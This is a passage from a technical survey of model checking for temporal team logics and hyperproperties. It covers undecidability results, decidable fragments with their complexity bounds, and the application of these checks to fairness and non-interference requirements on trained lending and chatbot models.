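If a trace may have more than one 1, it encodes a set of numbers. For instance, ∅{1}{0}{1}{0}… encodes the even numbers. A Kripke structure can generate every such trace with a blank initial state and two other states, labelled 0 and 1, if every state has arrows to both labelled states. This structure has a trace for every set of natural numbers, and therefore uncountably many traces. A team is a set of traces, so it encodes a set of sets of numbers, which is what third-order arithmetic quantifies over.

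To translate a whole sentence, Lück gives each variable its own part of the Kripke structure and marks the traces that run through it. The team starts with all the traces, and each quantifier then reduces one part:

| In the arithmetic sentence | In the team |
|---|---|
| There is a number x | Keep one trace in the part for x, and require it to have a 1 |
| There is a set A | Keep one trace in the part for A |
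| There is a set of sets S | Keep any subteam of the part for S |
| x is less than y | At some step, x has "end" and y has 1 |
| x belongs to A | At some step, x and A both have 1 |
| A belongs to S | Some trace in the part for S has its 1s at the same steps as A |
| Not | ~ |

"For every" needs no separate row, because it is "not there is … not". Addition and multiplication also need traces with three parallel tracks, so that each trace encodes three numbers. The addition table is then a team with one trace for (2, 3, 5), another for (4, 4, 8), and so on. The formula requires that such a team exist and satisfy the rules of addition, which can be stated using only the order of the numbers.

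Model checking is also no harder than third-order arithmetic. A trace is a relation between steps and atoms, and a team is a set of such relations, so third-order arithmetic can express each clause of the team semantics.

Lück's translation turns the continuum hypothesis into a finite Kripke structure and a TeamLTL formula. The standard axioms of set theory do not determine whether that structure satisfies that formula, so a faster computer or a better tool would not help.

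### Restrictions that do not help

Simpler temporal formulas do not avoid the problem. For model checking, Lück's translation uses only the operator F (and G, which is ~F~) and never nests temporal operators. In ordinary LTL, by contrast, the hardest cases need at least two levels of nesting.

For satisfiability, Lück's proof uses a formula that is true only of teams with every possible trace over the given atoms, apart from some auxiliary traces. The formula first requires, for each atom and each step, a trace in which that atom occurs only at that step. It then requires, for every set of these traces, another trace that combines them. Every trace is such a combination, so the team must be uncountable. HyperLTL has no formula like this, because every satisfiable HyperLTL sentence is true of some countable set of traces.

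A more natural restriction is to consider only *ultimately periodic* traces, which eventually repeat the same finite loop forever. A tool can store such a trace in finite space. The restriction changes nothing in ordinary LTL, because a structure that violates a formula always has an ultimately periodic trace that violates it, but it changes the problem in TeamLTL with ~. There are only countably many ultimately periodic traces, so we can number them and represent a team as a set of numbers instead of a set of sets.

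This lowers the difficulty only to that of second-order arithmetic, and Lück proves that the difficulty is the same even for traces that eventually stop changing, as the loan traces do. A single trace of this kind can no longer encode an arbitrary set of numbers, but it can still encode one number, so a team of them can encode a set. The lending models can still be checked, because each has at most eight traces and a program can try all the subteams of any finite list of traces.

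### Counters made of traces

Lück suggested that a sensible restriction on ~ might make the logic decidable. Virtema and colleagues later found that model checking is undecidable even when TeamLTL is extended only with inclusion atoms and Boolean disjunction, which are much weaker than ~.

The proof uses a *counter machine*, a simple program with three counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or tests whether it is zero, and then specifies the next instruction. After adding or subtracting, the machine may have a choice of two next instructions. The problem is to decide whether the machine has an infinite run that reaches a particular instruction b infinitely often. This problem is Σ¹₁-complete, which means it is one of the hardest problems at the Σ¹₁ level.

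A team can represent such a run. At each step, all traces agree on an atom for the current instruction. The value of a counter is the number of different remaining traces that have the atom c at that step. Consider one counter and the team

∅{c}{c}∅∅…

∅∅{c}{c}∅…

At steps 0 to 4 the counter has the values 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0.

The formulas have to make these values follow the program. The formula

c ∨ (¬c ∧ X ¬c)

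prevents a counter from rising. It splits the team into traces that have c now and traces that have c neither now nor at the next step, so no trace can newly acquire c. For an instruction that adds 1, a further part of the split may contain a single trace that does acquire it. Boolean disjunction limits this part to one trace, by requiring p ⩖ ¬p at every step for every atom p. If all traces agree on everything at all times, there is at most one trace. The inclusion atom ⊤ ⊆ c handles the zero test, because in a non-empty team it means that some trace has c.

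The complete formula requires that some non-empty subteam follow the program at every step and reach b infinitely often. Virtema and colleagues express "some non-empty subteam" with an inclusion atom and a splitjunction, so even this does not need ~. The Kripke structure only has to supply all the traces that might be needed. It has 16 states for each instruction, one for each combination of the three counter atoms and a spare atom d, with arrows between all of them.

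### Why the counters leak

Suppose the counter should rise to 2 and stay there:

∅{c}{c}{c}{c}…

∅∅{c}{c}{c}…

From step 2 on, both traces continue as {c}{c}{c}…, so they merge into one and the counter has the value 1 instead of 2. The traces would stay distinct if they differed in the spare atom d, but the formula doesn't require this. The formula therefore describes a *lossy* counter machine, whose counters may drop at any moment without an instruction.

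Whether a lossy machine can reach b infinitely often is still undecidable, but only at the level of the halting problem. This is because in any infinite list of counter values, some later entry is at least as large as an earlier one in all three counters, so the machine can lose the difference and repeat the steps between them forever. An exhaustive search can find such a loop if one exists. Virtema and colleagues' first theorem is therefore that model checking with inclusion atoms and ⩖ is at least as hard as the halting problem.

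A single use of the subteam quantifier A repairs the leak. For one atom the extra condition is

A (G (c ⩖ ¬c) ⩖ G F ((⊤ ⊆ c) ∧ (⊥ ⊆ c)))

In every subteam, either all traces agree on c at every step, or at infinitely many steps some traces have c and others lack it. The full version treats the other counters and the spare atom d the same way. For a pair of traces, this means that if they differ at all, they must differ at infinitely many steps, so they can never merge. The pair above violates the condition because they differ only at step 1, but it would pass if one of them also had d at every second step.

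With exact counters, the formula describes an ordinary counter machine, and model checking becomes at least Σ¹₁-hard. Since A φ can be written as ~(⊤ ∨ ~φ), the formula needs only two occurrences of ~, in addition to the inclusion atoms and ⩖.

This matters for fairness specifications because inclusion atoms are the natural way to require the same possible outcomes for both groups. An engineer who avoids ~ but combines these atoms freely with ⩖ is still using a language that has no general checking algorithm. Allowing ~ only in the formula ~⊥, "the team is not empty", doesn't solve the problem either, because ~⊥ can define every inclusion atom when combined with ⩖ and the one-trace quantifier A¹.

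Gutsfeld and colleagues also use machines with two counters to show that a related branching-time team logic is highly undecidable with ⩖ alone. In this logic, a formula holds if some schedule of the traces makes it true.

### Negation needs the splitjunction to do damage

HyperLTL has full negation, yet its model checking is decidable. Negating a HyperLTL sentence turns "for all traces" into "for some trace" and vice versa, but the sentence still refers to a fixed number of traces. In TeamLTL, by contrast, a splitjunction chooses a whole set of traces, and the negation ~ turns "some way to split the team" into "every way to split the team".

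Krebs and colleagues show that TeamLTL with ~ is checkable without the splitjunction, because the checker never has to consider part of the team. It only needs to track which states the runs can have reached at each step, and a finite graph has finitely many sets of states. But a finite graph can have uncountably many traces, and the splitjunction can divide them into two parts that need not be the trace sets of any finite graph. Nobody seems to know whether the splitjunction alone, without ~ or new atoms, makes the problem undecidable.

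Synchronous time probably also helps make the logic uncheckable. Lück's method for comparing two numbers requires a common clock, and Kontinen and colleagues obtain normal forms and some positive complexity results for asynchronous TeamLTL with Boolean negation.

The undecidability theorems rule out one algorithm for all formulas and structures, but many individual formulas with ~ are easy to check. For "somebody gets a loan", ~X ¬a, a program only has to look for a path to the state "approved". The team formula for non-interference over a whole history,

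~(⊤ ∨ (G dep(; l) ∧ ~G dep(; o)))

contains exactly the dangerous combination of ~ and ∨. Yet it is equivalent to a condition on pairs of traces, so self-composition can check it. A tool could accept formulas of this kind and reject or give up on others. It could not promise an answer for everything its users might write.

### The same limit in second-order HyperLTL

HyperLTL reaches the same limit if its quantifiers can range over sets of traces. *Second-Order Hyperproperties* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) introduced this extension, called second-order HyperLTL, to express requirements such as *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

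In one example, each step of a run shows a letter. Agent 1 sees only the letters a and d, and agent 2 sees only c and d. Suppose the actual run is aaaddd… Agent 2 cannot distinguish it from aabddd…, agent 1 cannot distinguish aabddd… from aacddd…, and agent 2 cannot distinguish aacddd… from abcddd… The second letter of this last run is b, so "the second letter is a" is true of the actual run but is not common knowledge. Longer runs can require longer chains, so no fixed number of trace quantifiers covers all cases. A formula of Second-order HyperLTL can instead require a set of runs that contains the actual run and every run that some agent confuses with a member of the set, with the fact true in all its members.

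Beutner and colleagues showed that model checking for this logic is undecidable, and Frenkel and colleagues showed that it is equivalent in difficulty to third-order arithmetic, like model checking for TeamLTL with ~. This remains true if the sets may contain only the system's own traces, as subteams do, or if formulas can quantify only over the smallest or largest sets that meet a condition.

Model checking becomes easier if every such set is a *least fixed point*, which means that we can build it up by repeatedly adding the traces that a HyperLTL formula requires. Common knowledge has this form, since we can start with the actual run and keep adding runs that some agent confuses with one already in the set. Even so, the problem is equivalent to second-order arithmetic. The results for the different logics are:

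| Logic | Difficulty of model checking |
|---|---|
| HyperLTL | Decidable |
| HyperQPTL | Decidable |
| TeamLTL with ⊆ and ⩖ | At least the halting problem |
| TeamLTL with ⊆, ⩖ and one use of A | At least Σ¹₁ |
| TeamLTL with ~, ultimately periodic traces only | Second-order arithmetic |
| Second-order HyperLTL, least fixed points only | Second-order arithmetic |
| TeamLTL with ~ | Third-order arithmetic |
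| Second-order HyperLTL | Third-order arithmetic |
| HyperQPTL⁺ | Third-order arithmetic |

HyperQPTL, whose marks are the same on all traces, is decidable. Letting the marks pick out any set of traces gives HyperQPTL⁺, which is as hard as TeamLTL with ~.

HyperLTL has less of an advantage in satisfiability. Its satisfiability problem is Σ¹₁-complete, so a tool cannot always detect a self-contradictory HyperLTL specification either.

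Despite these results, Beutner and colleagues built a checker, HySO, for formulas that quantify over smallest and largest sets. It approximates these sets, building a lower bound by adding traces step by step and an upper bound by learning automata. The fact is common knowledge if it is true in every trace in the upper bound, and is not common knowledge if it is false in some trace in the lower bound. Either verdict is reliable, but for some inputs the bounds may never become close enough to give one.

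## The fragments that can be checked, and at what cost

No algorithm can check all of TeamLTL with full negation, but most of the requirements on learned systems belong to fragments that an algorithm can check. Arguments below without a named source follow from the definitions.

Complexity theory often measures such algorithms by the memory they need in the worst case. PSPACE allows an amount polynomial in the size of the input, here the Kripke structure and the formula. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount, 2-EXPSPACE an exponential of an exponential, and so on. A problem is *complete* for a class if it is one of the hardest problems in that class. Model checking for ordinary LTL is already PSPACE-complete, yet engineers use it routinely, partly because their formulas tend to be short. A PSPACE bound for checking a hyperproperty is therefore encouraging, although the algorithm may still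 take exponential time.

### HyperLTL

Several of the algorithms for TeamLTL translate a formula into HyperLTL or HyperQPTL. The cost of these logics depends on how often the quantifiers at the front switch between ∀ and ∃. Virtema and colleagues give the known bounds:

| Quantifiers | Cost | Cost if the formula is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Only ∀ | PSPACE-complete | NL-complete |
| One switch, such as ∀∃ | EXPSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
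| k switches | k-EXPSPACE-complete | |

NL is a class of problems that take only polynomial time. For two universal quantifiers, the algorithm is self-composition.

Each switch makes checking harder because it requires a negation. To refute "for every run π there is a matching run π′", a checker must find a π that no π′ matches. It can build an automaton that recognises the runs with a match, but turning this into one for the runs without a match can make it exponentially larger. Each further switch can cause another exponential increase. An automaton with 10 states could grow to about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states and then to 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. Krebs and colleagues point out that most information-flow requirements in the literature need at most one switch.

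### Formulas without a splitjunction

Krebs and colleagues prove that model checking TeamLTL without the splitjunction is in PSPACE. Let S₀ be the set of initial states, and let Sₖ₊₁ contain all successors of the states in Sₖ. After k steps, the team consists of all traces that start in Sₖ. The atom p is true of this team if every state in Sₖ has p, and ¬p is true if none does. We can therefore evaluate the formula on the sequence S₀, S₁, S₂, … much as we would evaluate an LTL formula on one trace.

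In the biased lending model, S₀ contains the four applicant states, and every later set contains "approved" and "refused". The formula F a, "at some step everybody has a loan", is false because no set in this sequence consists only of states where a holds.

A structure with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, so the sequence must start repeating within 2ⁿ steps. The checker stores only the current set and a step counter, which takes little memory, but the check can take a long time. Suppose a structure consists of ten separate loops whose lengths are the primes from 2 to 29. Each loop starts at its first state, and p holds only at its last. The structure has 129 states, but p first holds in all the loops together at step 6,469,693,229. A checker that goes through the sets one by one would need that many steps to confirm F p.

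The same method handles dependence, inclusion and other generalised atoms. To evaluate (h, X a, g) ⊆ (h, X a, ¬g), an LTL checker determines which of the eight combinations of h, X a and g occur on some trace from the current set of states. The atom holds if every combination that occurs also occurs with the opposite value of g. This check takes polynomial memory, whereas the general bound for the ∀∃ HyperLTL version is EXPSPACE. The method also covers G [x, y]_B (independence at every step), for which no HyperLTL sentence is known.

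Some splitjunctions are harmless too. Consider ¬q ∨ φ, where φ is downward closed. It is true exactly when φ is true of all the traces that have q now. Those are the traces that start from states in Sₖ labelled q, so the checker can discard the other states and continue. This works whenever one side of the splitjunction concerns only the current step. For example, the formula

G (¬q ∨ F p)

means that whenever some runs receive a request q at the same step, there is a common later step at which all of them have the response p. It stays within PSPACE. The formula for equal opportunity in possible outcomes, ¬r ∨ (r ∧ ((X a, g) ⊆ (X a, ¬g))), is also checkable this way. Its inclusion atom is not downward closed, but the atom r forces exactly the applicants who would repay into the right part.

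### Formulas about at most k traces

The truth of a k-coherent formula depends only on subteams of at most k traces. Virtema and colleagues check such formulas, even those containing ~, by translating them into HyperLTL with k universal quantifiers, as described earlier. The translation turns each splitjunction into a list of ways to divide the trace variables.

The list makes the translation computationally demanding. Two variables can be divided in nine ways, so ten nested splitjunctions can lead to 9¹⁰ cases, about 3.5 billion. The general bound for a fixed k is therefore EXPSPACE. For a fixed formula the problem is in NL, so long formulas are a greater obstacle than large structures.

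The whole-history version of non-interference belongs to this fragment. Its formula was

A (~G dep(; l) ⩖ G dep(; o))

or, with the quantifier A written out,

~(⊤ ∨ (G dep(; l) ∧ ~G dep(; o)))

This formula is 2-coherent. If a team violates it, some subteam agrees on Ben's input l at every step but disagrees on his output o at some step. Two traces in that subteam therefore have different outputs at that step. They agree on l at every step, so these two traces alone violate the formula. Conversely, if two traces of a team violate the formula, the whole team does too, because A quantifies over every subteam.

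We can now apply the translation to π and π′. The only splitjunction has ⊤ on its left, so only the right part matters. In five of the nine divisions, the right part contains at most one trace. One trace cannot disagree with itself about o, so ~G dep(; o) is false and these cases drop out. In the other four, both traces are in the right part, and each case gives the same condition: the traces agree on l throughout but not on o. Negating this condition gives

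∀π. ∀π′. G (l_π ↔ l_π′) → G (o_π ↔ o_π′)

which is the usual HyperLTL sentence, so checking the formula costs no more than self-composition.

A 2-coherent requirement need not be 2-safety. When inputs keep arriving, this requirement has no finite proof of violation, as explained earlier, so someone watching a running service, who sees only finite prefixes, can never confirm a violation. A model checker can work with infinite traces because it can look for two paths that eventually repeat a loop together.

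### Recognising a coherent formula

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula is k-coherent. Virtema and colleagues prove this even for k = 1 and for formulas with only inclusion atoms and ⩖ added.

The proof reduces satisfiability, which is undecidable for these formulas, to 1-coherence. For each such formula φ, one can write an LTL formula φ\* that agrees with φ on single traces. If no non-empty team satisfies φ, then φ is 1-coherent, because it fails on every trace and on every larger team, and φ\* is unsatisfiable. Conversely, if φ is 1-coherent and φ\* is unsatisfiable, then φ fails on every trace and so on every non-empty team. An algorithm for 1-coherence, together with an LTL satisfiability checker for φ\*, would therefore decide whether φ is satisfiable.

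We can avoid the problem by using only constructions that preserve coherence. Suppose a violation of φ needs at most j traces and a violation of ψ at most k. Then the following rules hold:

| Formula | Traces needed for a violation |
|---|---|
| Any flat formula | 1 |
| dep(x; y) | 2 |
| φ ∧ ψ | the larger of j and k |
| φ ⩖ ψ | j + k |
| X φ or G φ | j |
| α ∨ φ, where α is flat | j |
| A (~χ ⩖ φ), where χ is downward closed | j |

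The rule for ⩖ holds because a team that violates φ ⩖ ψ has j traces that violate φ and k traces that violate ψ, and together these violate both sides. For α ∨ φ, every trace that fails α has to go in the part that must satisfy φ, so j of those traces are enough to show a violation. The last rule generalises the argument for non-interference, where χ is G dep(; l) and φ is G dep(; o).

The rules also cover robustness with a confidence threshold,

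X ¬c ∨ (X c ∧ dep(u; X a) ∧ dep(v; X a))

The left side is flat, and a violation of the right side needs at most two traces, so the formula is 2-coherent. One can also write it as a short HyperLTL sentence about two confident runs, so checking it stays in PSPACE.

There is no rule for F or U. As shown earlier, F p is not k-coherent for any k.

### Left-flat formulas

Virtema and colleagues define the *left-flat* fragment for TeamLTL with ⩖ and A¹. It requires a flat formula on the left of every "until" and "weak until", but allows F in front of any formula. They treat G φ as short for φ W ⊥, so G may also be applied only to flat formulas. This excludes G dep(l; o), which the previous methods already cover.

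Formulas in this fragment refer to only finitely many common points in time, so HyperQPTL can mark those points before it looks at any trace. Suppose every run of a service must reload its model at one of two fixed times. With p for "reloading", the team formula is F p ∨ F p, and its translation amounts to

∃q. ∃r. ∀π. F q ∧ F r ∧ (G (q → p_π) ∨ G (r → p_π))

The marks q and r are the same on all traces. Once the traces have these marks, each trace can be tested separately, and the splitjunction becomes an ordinary "or". For a Boolean disjunction, another mark records which side the whole team satisfies.

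The restriction to flat formulas keeps the number of marks bounded. The formula G (φ ∨ ψ) may need a different split at every step, and each split could have its own deadlines.

The translation is only linearly longer than the original formula, and its quantifiers switch once, from ∃ to ∀. To produce the marks, the checker adds two states to the Kripke structure whose paths generate every possible sequence of marks. Model checking for the left-flat fragment is therefore in EXPSPACE, and in PSPACE for a fixed formula. Beyond simple deadlines, the fragment includes requirements such as

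F dep(a; b) ∨ F dep(c; d)

HyperLTL cannot express the property that the runs can be divided into two parts, one with a step at which a determines b and the other with a step at which c determines d.

Flatness is the same as 1-coherence, so recognising left-flat formulas is also undecidable. Putting A¹ in front of the left operand of every "until" avoids this problem. The new operand is always flat, and it means the same as the original if the original was already flat.

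### Asynchronous time

The set-based asynchronous semantics of Kontinen and colleagues gave one of the first positive complexity results for temporal team logics. Every formula with ⩖ has the normal form α₁ ⩖ … ⩖ αₙ, so a tool can run an ordinary LTL checker once for each αᵢ, although n may be large.

The logic can express only "and" and "or" combinations of HyperLTL sentences with one universal quantifier. These can express "income alone decides approval", but not non-interference when inputs keep arriving.

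To prove this, suppose that some combination of one-quantifier sentences expresses non-interference, and let α₁, …, αₙ be the LTL formulas in it. Whether a team satisfies the combination depends only on which of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of truth values α₁, …, αₙ take on its traces. Consider runs in which Ben asks one question, at step j, and the chatbot answers at the next step. Among 2ⁿ + 1 choices of j there must be two, say 5 and 8, whose runs have the same pattern. Now add a run in which Ben asks at step 5 and gets no answer:

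- Together with the answered run for step 5, it violates non-interference, since the inputs are the same and the outputs differ.
- Together with the answered run for step 8, it satisfies non-interference, since the inputs differ.

The two teams have the same patterns, so the combination cannot distinguish them. The proof also works if the combination may contain "not". It therefore covers the asynchronous logic with the restricted use of ~ described earlier, which adds only negations of one-quantifier sentences.

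### InqLTL: implication between subteams

The formula for whole-history non-interference needed ~ only because TeamLTL has no implication that applies to subteams. *Inquisitive Team Semantics of LTL* (Bozzelli, Litak and colleagues, 2025) makes this implication a basic operator. Its logic, InqLTL, replaces the splitjunction with ⩖ and writes the implication as φ → ψ, which holds when every subteam that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ.

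The name comes from inquisitive logic, which extends logic from statements to questions. In this reading, l ⩖ ¬l is the question whether l is true, and a team settles it if all its traces agree on l. Non-interference becomes

G (l ⩖ ¬l) → G (o ⩖ ¬o)

Any set of runs that settles what Ben typed must also settle what Ben sees.

It is easy to add exceptions to this formula. Suppose Ana allows the chatbot to tell Ben whether she is at home, m, but nothing else. The requirement is then

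(G (m ⩖ ¬m) ∧ G (l ⩖ ¬l)) → G (o ⩖ ¬o)

which compares only runs that agree on m. Bozzelli and colleagues use the same form for a password checker, which has to reveal whether a password is correct. InqLTL can also express several other operators. The subteam quantifier A φ is ⊤ → φ. Negation ¬φ is short for φ → ⊥, so it means that no non-empty subteam satisfies φ, and A¹ φ is ¬¬φ.

Model checking is decidable for the *left-positive* fragment. In this fragment, the left side of an implication may not contain another implication, and may contain ¬ only in front of atoms. Elsewhere, ¬ may stand in front of any InqLTL formula. All the formulas above are left-positive.

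The algorithm extends the method of reachable sets. A *macro-path* is a sequence of sets of states in which each state has a successor in the next set and, except in the first set, a predecessor in the previous set. It represents all paths whose state at each step belongs to the set at that step. Some teams cannot be represented exactly by a macro-path. Suppose a structure has two states, s and t, each with arrows to itself and the other, and the runs sss… and ttt… make up a team. The only macro-path that contains both runs is {s,t}{s,t}{s,t}…, which also contains every other run.

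This loss of detail does not affect the result for the left-positive fragment. A left side without implications depends only on which states the team occupies at each step, so if a team satisfies the left side, the larger team of all paths in its macro-path does too. The right side is downward closed, so if it is true of the larger team, it is also true of the original. A checker therefore only has to test the larger teams. If the left side contained an implication, it could be true of the original team and false of the larger one, and the checker might miss a violation.

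Bozzelli and colleagues build an automaton that reads macro-paths, and prove that model checking is k-EXPSPACE-complete for formulas with implications nested up to depth k, not counting ¬. At depth 0, the problem is in PSPACE. Non-interference has depth 1, so the general algorithm may need exponential memory, although self-composition can check this formula in PSPACE. InqLTL is more useful when the right side of the implication contains a common deadline, since such a formula may not be k-coherent. Adding ~ makes model checking undecidable again, and at least as hard as second-order arithmetic.

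One of their examples is G (q → F p), the team version of "every request gets a response". Bozzelli and colleagues conjecture that neither TeamLTL nor HyperQPTL can express it, but in fact both can. All subteams that satisfy q consist of traces that have q now, and F p is downward closed, so it is enough to check F p on the team of all such traces. This is the TeamLTL formula G (¬q ∨ F p) from above. In HyperQPTL, let one(s) be short for "s marks exactly one step". The requirement is then

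∀s. ∃r. ∀π. one(s) → (one(r) ∧ F (s ∧ F r) ∧ (F (s ∧ q_π) → F (r ∧ p_π)))

For every step s there is a step r, no earlier than s, such that p holds at r in every run where q holds at s.

### What is still open

As of October 2025, no algorithm was known for model checking TeamLTL with the splitjunction, with or without dependence atoms. A revision of the paper by Krebs and colleagues that month left the complexity open for the version without extra atoms. It proves only that this problem is PSPACE-hard. With dependence atoms, the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem that a program allowed to guess can solve in exponential time.

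A realistic formula that none of these methods covers is the example with three inputs:

G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o)

Two runs cannot both go in the left part if, at some step, they agree on i₁ and i₂ but have different outputs. Similar conflicts arise in the right part. A set of runs violates the formula if these conflicts make the set impossible to divide. Placing one run on the left may force a second to the right, which forces a third to the left, and so on, until the first run has to go to the right. Another chain may rule out the right side too. Such chains can be arbitrarily long, so the formula is not k-coherent for any k.

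A search can still eventually find any violation of this formula. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, if every finite set of runs can be divided in the required way, the whole team can be too. A checker can therefore test all sets of one run, then of two, then of three, and so on, using HyperLTL with only universal quantifiers each time. This search never ends if the system is correct.

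A finite list of recorded runs is easier to check. Krebs and colleagues prove that path checking is PSPACE-complete for traces that eventually repeat a loop. This holds even with dependence atoms, other generalised atoms and ~, so an auditor with a log of 200 loan decisions can use the full logic. Path checking for ordinary LTL takes only polynomial time. It is harder here because the checker has to try different ways of splitting the set of traces, and because loops of different lengths rarely line up. A set of 200 traces has 3²⁰⁰ splits, since each trace can go into the left part, the right part or both.

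Satisfiability is also easier than for HyperLTL. If a TeamLTL formula is true of some non-empty team, downward closure makes it true of a single trace, so an LTL tool can detect a self-contradictory specification. Satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, and Krebs and colleagues show that it stays in PSPACE when dependence atoms are added. But a formula can pass this test even if no useful system satisfies it, since the test only requires one trace that does.

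### Costs of the individual requirements

The table gives the lowest bound that follows from the methods above:

| Requirement | Formula | Fragment | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every high earner gets the loan | ¬h ∨ X a | Flat | PSPACE |
| Income alone decides | dep(h; X a) | No splitjunction; 2-coherent | PSPACE |
| Robustness above a confidence threshold | X ¬c ∨ (X c ∧ dep(u; X a) ∧ dep(v; X a)) | 2-coherent | PSPACE |
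| Same input at a step, same output at that step | G dep(l; o) | No splitjunction; 2-coherent | PSPACE |
| Same input history, same output history | A (~G dep(; l) ⩖ G dep(; o)) | 2-coherent | PSPACE |
| Same possible outcomes for both groups | (h, X a, g) ⊆ (h, X a, ¬g) | No splitjunction | PSPACE |
| x and y independent at every step | G [x, y]_B | No splitjunction | PSPACE |
| One counterpart with the opposite secret for the entire run | ∀π. ∃π′. G ((o_π ↔ o_π′) ∧ (s_π ↔ ¬s_π′)) | HyperLTL, one switch | EXPSPACE |
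| One deadline for all runs | F p | No splitjunction | PSPACE |
| A common response time for simultaneous requests | G (¬q ∨ F p) | Splits only on the current step | PSPACE |
| One of two common times for each run | F p ∨ F p | Left-flat | EXPSPACE |
| Two parts with different dependencies | G dep(i₁, i₂; o) ∨ G dep(i₂, i₃; o) | None known | Search finds violations only |

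## From a trained model to something a checker can read

The computing resources these checks need depend on the size of a Kripke structure, and a trained network does not come with one. For a small network, we can build the structure exactly. If a lending network has 20 yes-or-no inputs, we can run it on all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applicants and draw an arrow from each to "approved" or "refused". With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible applicants, and if the application contains free text, listing them all is infeasible. The checker then needs either a simplified model of the system or a limited set of its runs.

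### Abstractions with extra runs

An *abstraction* is a smaller model that leaves out detail. A common kind keeps every run of the real system but may also have runs that the system lacks. Suppose an engineer builds an abstraction of the income model and cannot work out what the network does with low earners outside the group. To be safe, the abstraction allows both answers for them. It then has five traces: the four real ones and the extra trace ∅{a}{a}…

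If a downward closed formula is true of the abstraction, it is true of the real system, because the real system is a subteam. This applies to TeamLTL with dependence atoms and ⩖. A formula that is false of the abstraction may still be true of the real system. For example, dep(h; X a) is false of the five traces, since {g}∅∅… and ∅{a}{a}… have the same income and different answers, but it is true of the income model. To check whether a violation is real, the engineer can run the network on the two applicants these traces represent. If their answers differ, the violation is real; otherwise, the abstraction needs more detail.

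For inclusion atoms, neither a true nor a false verdict on the traces carries over to the model. The atom (h, X a, g) ⊆ (h, X a, ¬g) requires the same possible outcomes for both groups. It is false of the five traces, because the extra approval has no counterpart in the other group, yet the income model satisfies it. Passing the biased model would be a worse error. This would happen if an engineer who knows nothing about the network allowed both answers for everybody, because the resulting eight traces satisfy the atom.

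To prove an inclusion atom, we also need runs that we know exist, for instance because somebody has observed them. If every combination of values in the abstraction has a counterpart among these runs, the atom is true of the real system.

An abstraction for a synchronous formula must also preserve the timing. *Verifying Asynchronous Hyperproperties in Reactive Systems* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2025) reports that abstractions typically simplify the data and keep one abstract step for each real step. If an abstraction merged several steps into one, G dep(l; o) would compare different moments than it does in the real system.

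### Automata learned from a network

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and updates a vector of numbers after each. The vector has too many possible values to list, but the network may still behave like a machine with a few dozen states. Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm, from 1987, learns such a machine from the answers to two kinds of question: how the system responds to a given input, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav applied it to recurrent networks in 2018. One can answer the first kind by running the network, but there is no practical way to answer the second exactly for a large network, so one has to rely on tests or an approximate comparison.

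A *policy*, which chooses an agent's actions, can be easier to convert. If the environment has finitely many states and the policy always chooses the same action in the same state, we can run the policy once in each state and record where the action leads. The result is exact for that model of the environment.

A learned automaton, by contrast, may add runs and may also miss real ones, so a pass or a failure on the automaton may not hold for the network. Random tests can limit the error. If the automaton and the network agree on 3,000 random inputs, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.1% of inputs. This bound doesn't help much with a condition on pairs, because a single wrong answer can violate dep(h; X a), and the automaton could still be wrong about almost a thousand of a million applicants. The automaton is more useful for finding violations, since we can replay each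 one on the network.

### Modelling the service around the model

Some requirements depend more on the service than on the network inside it. *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) models a hiring process in which the applicant and the recruiter each choose one of three jobs and one of two genders in every round. The applicant gets an offer if the choices match. This gives 36 states and an initial state, with arrows from every state to every state, so the recruiter may choose any job and gender in any round. If a trained model took the recruiter's place, the service would have only some of these runs, so any downward closed formula true of the structure would also be true of the service.

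Finkbeiner and Siber use the example to study explanations. In one version, applicants see the recruiter's preferences after each decision, so they know what they would have had to change to get an offer. In the other, they don't see the preferences. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber, 2025) treats a similar question for an auction with three bidders, where showing all the bids explains a loss but may violate the other bidders' privacy. The paper's prototype checks explainability and privacy requirements on systems of up to several thousand states.

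If we let the model answer freely, the non-interference formula dep(l; X o) fails however carefully the service isolates Ana's data. We can check the model's context instead. Let c describe the text that the service passes to the model on Ben's behalf. If dep(l; X c) is true, Ben's question alone determines this text.

So Ana's data cannot affect Ben's answer, as long as the answer depends only on the context and an independent random seed. The checker cannot confirm this assumption, and batching on the server can violate it. The check also does not cover anything the model learned about Ana in training.

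### Answers of limited length

If a service has finitely many prompts and cuts off every answer after a fixed number of tokens, it has finitely many traces. A program could then list them and try every split, so model checking is decidable even with ~. But the list is usually far too long to check. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens. Keeping only the three most likely tokens at each step still leaves 3⁵⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10²³⁸, for a single prompt. Exhaustive checking is realistic only for very short outputs, such as a label or a yes-or-no decision.

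A graph can be much smaller than the list of its traces. Suppose an applicant answers 20 yes-or-no questions, one per step. A *tree-shaped* structure, in which paths never rejoin, needs 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 states to represent every possible sequence of answers. An *acyclic* structure, in which paths may rejoin but loops occur only at the end, needs 41 states, one for the start and two for each question.

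Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Rohde (2026), in *Complexity of Model Checking Second-Order Hyperproperties on Finite Structures*, worked out what this compactness costs. They studied second-order HyperLTL, with sets that contain only the system's own traces. For a fixed formula, the cost in the size of the structure is:

| Logic | Tree-shaped | Acyclic |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order HyperLTL | In PSPACE | In EXPSPACE |
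| Second-order HyperLTL, least fixed points only | P-complete (polynomial time) | EXP-complete (exponential time) |

On general structures, both logics are undecidable.

The bounds in the first row also apply to TeamLTL with ~, even if the formula is not fixed. A tree with n states has at most n traces, so we can list them and use path checking, which is in PSPACE. An acyclic graph with n states has at most 2ⁿ traces, because the set of states on a path determines their order. Path checking then uses memory polynomial in the length of an exponentially long list, which is within EXPSPACE.

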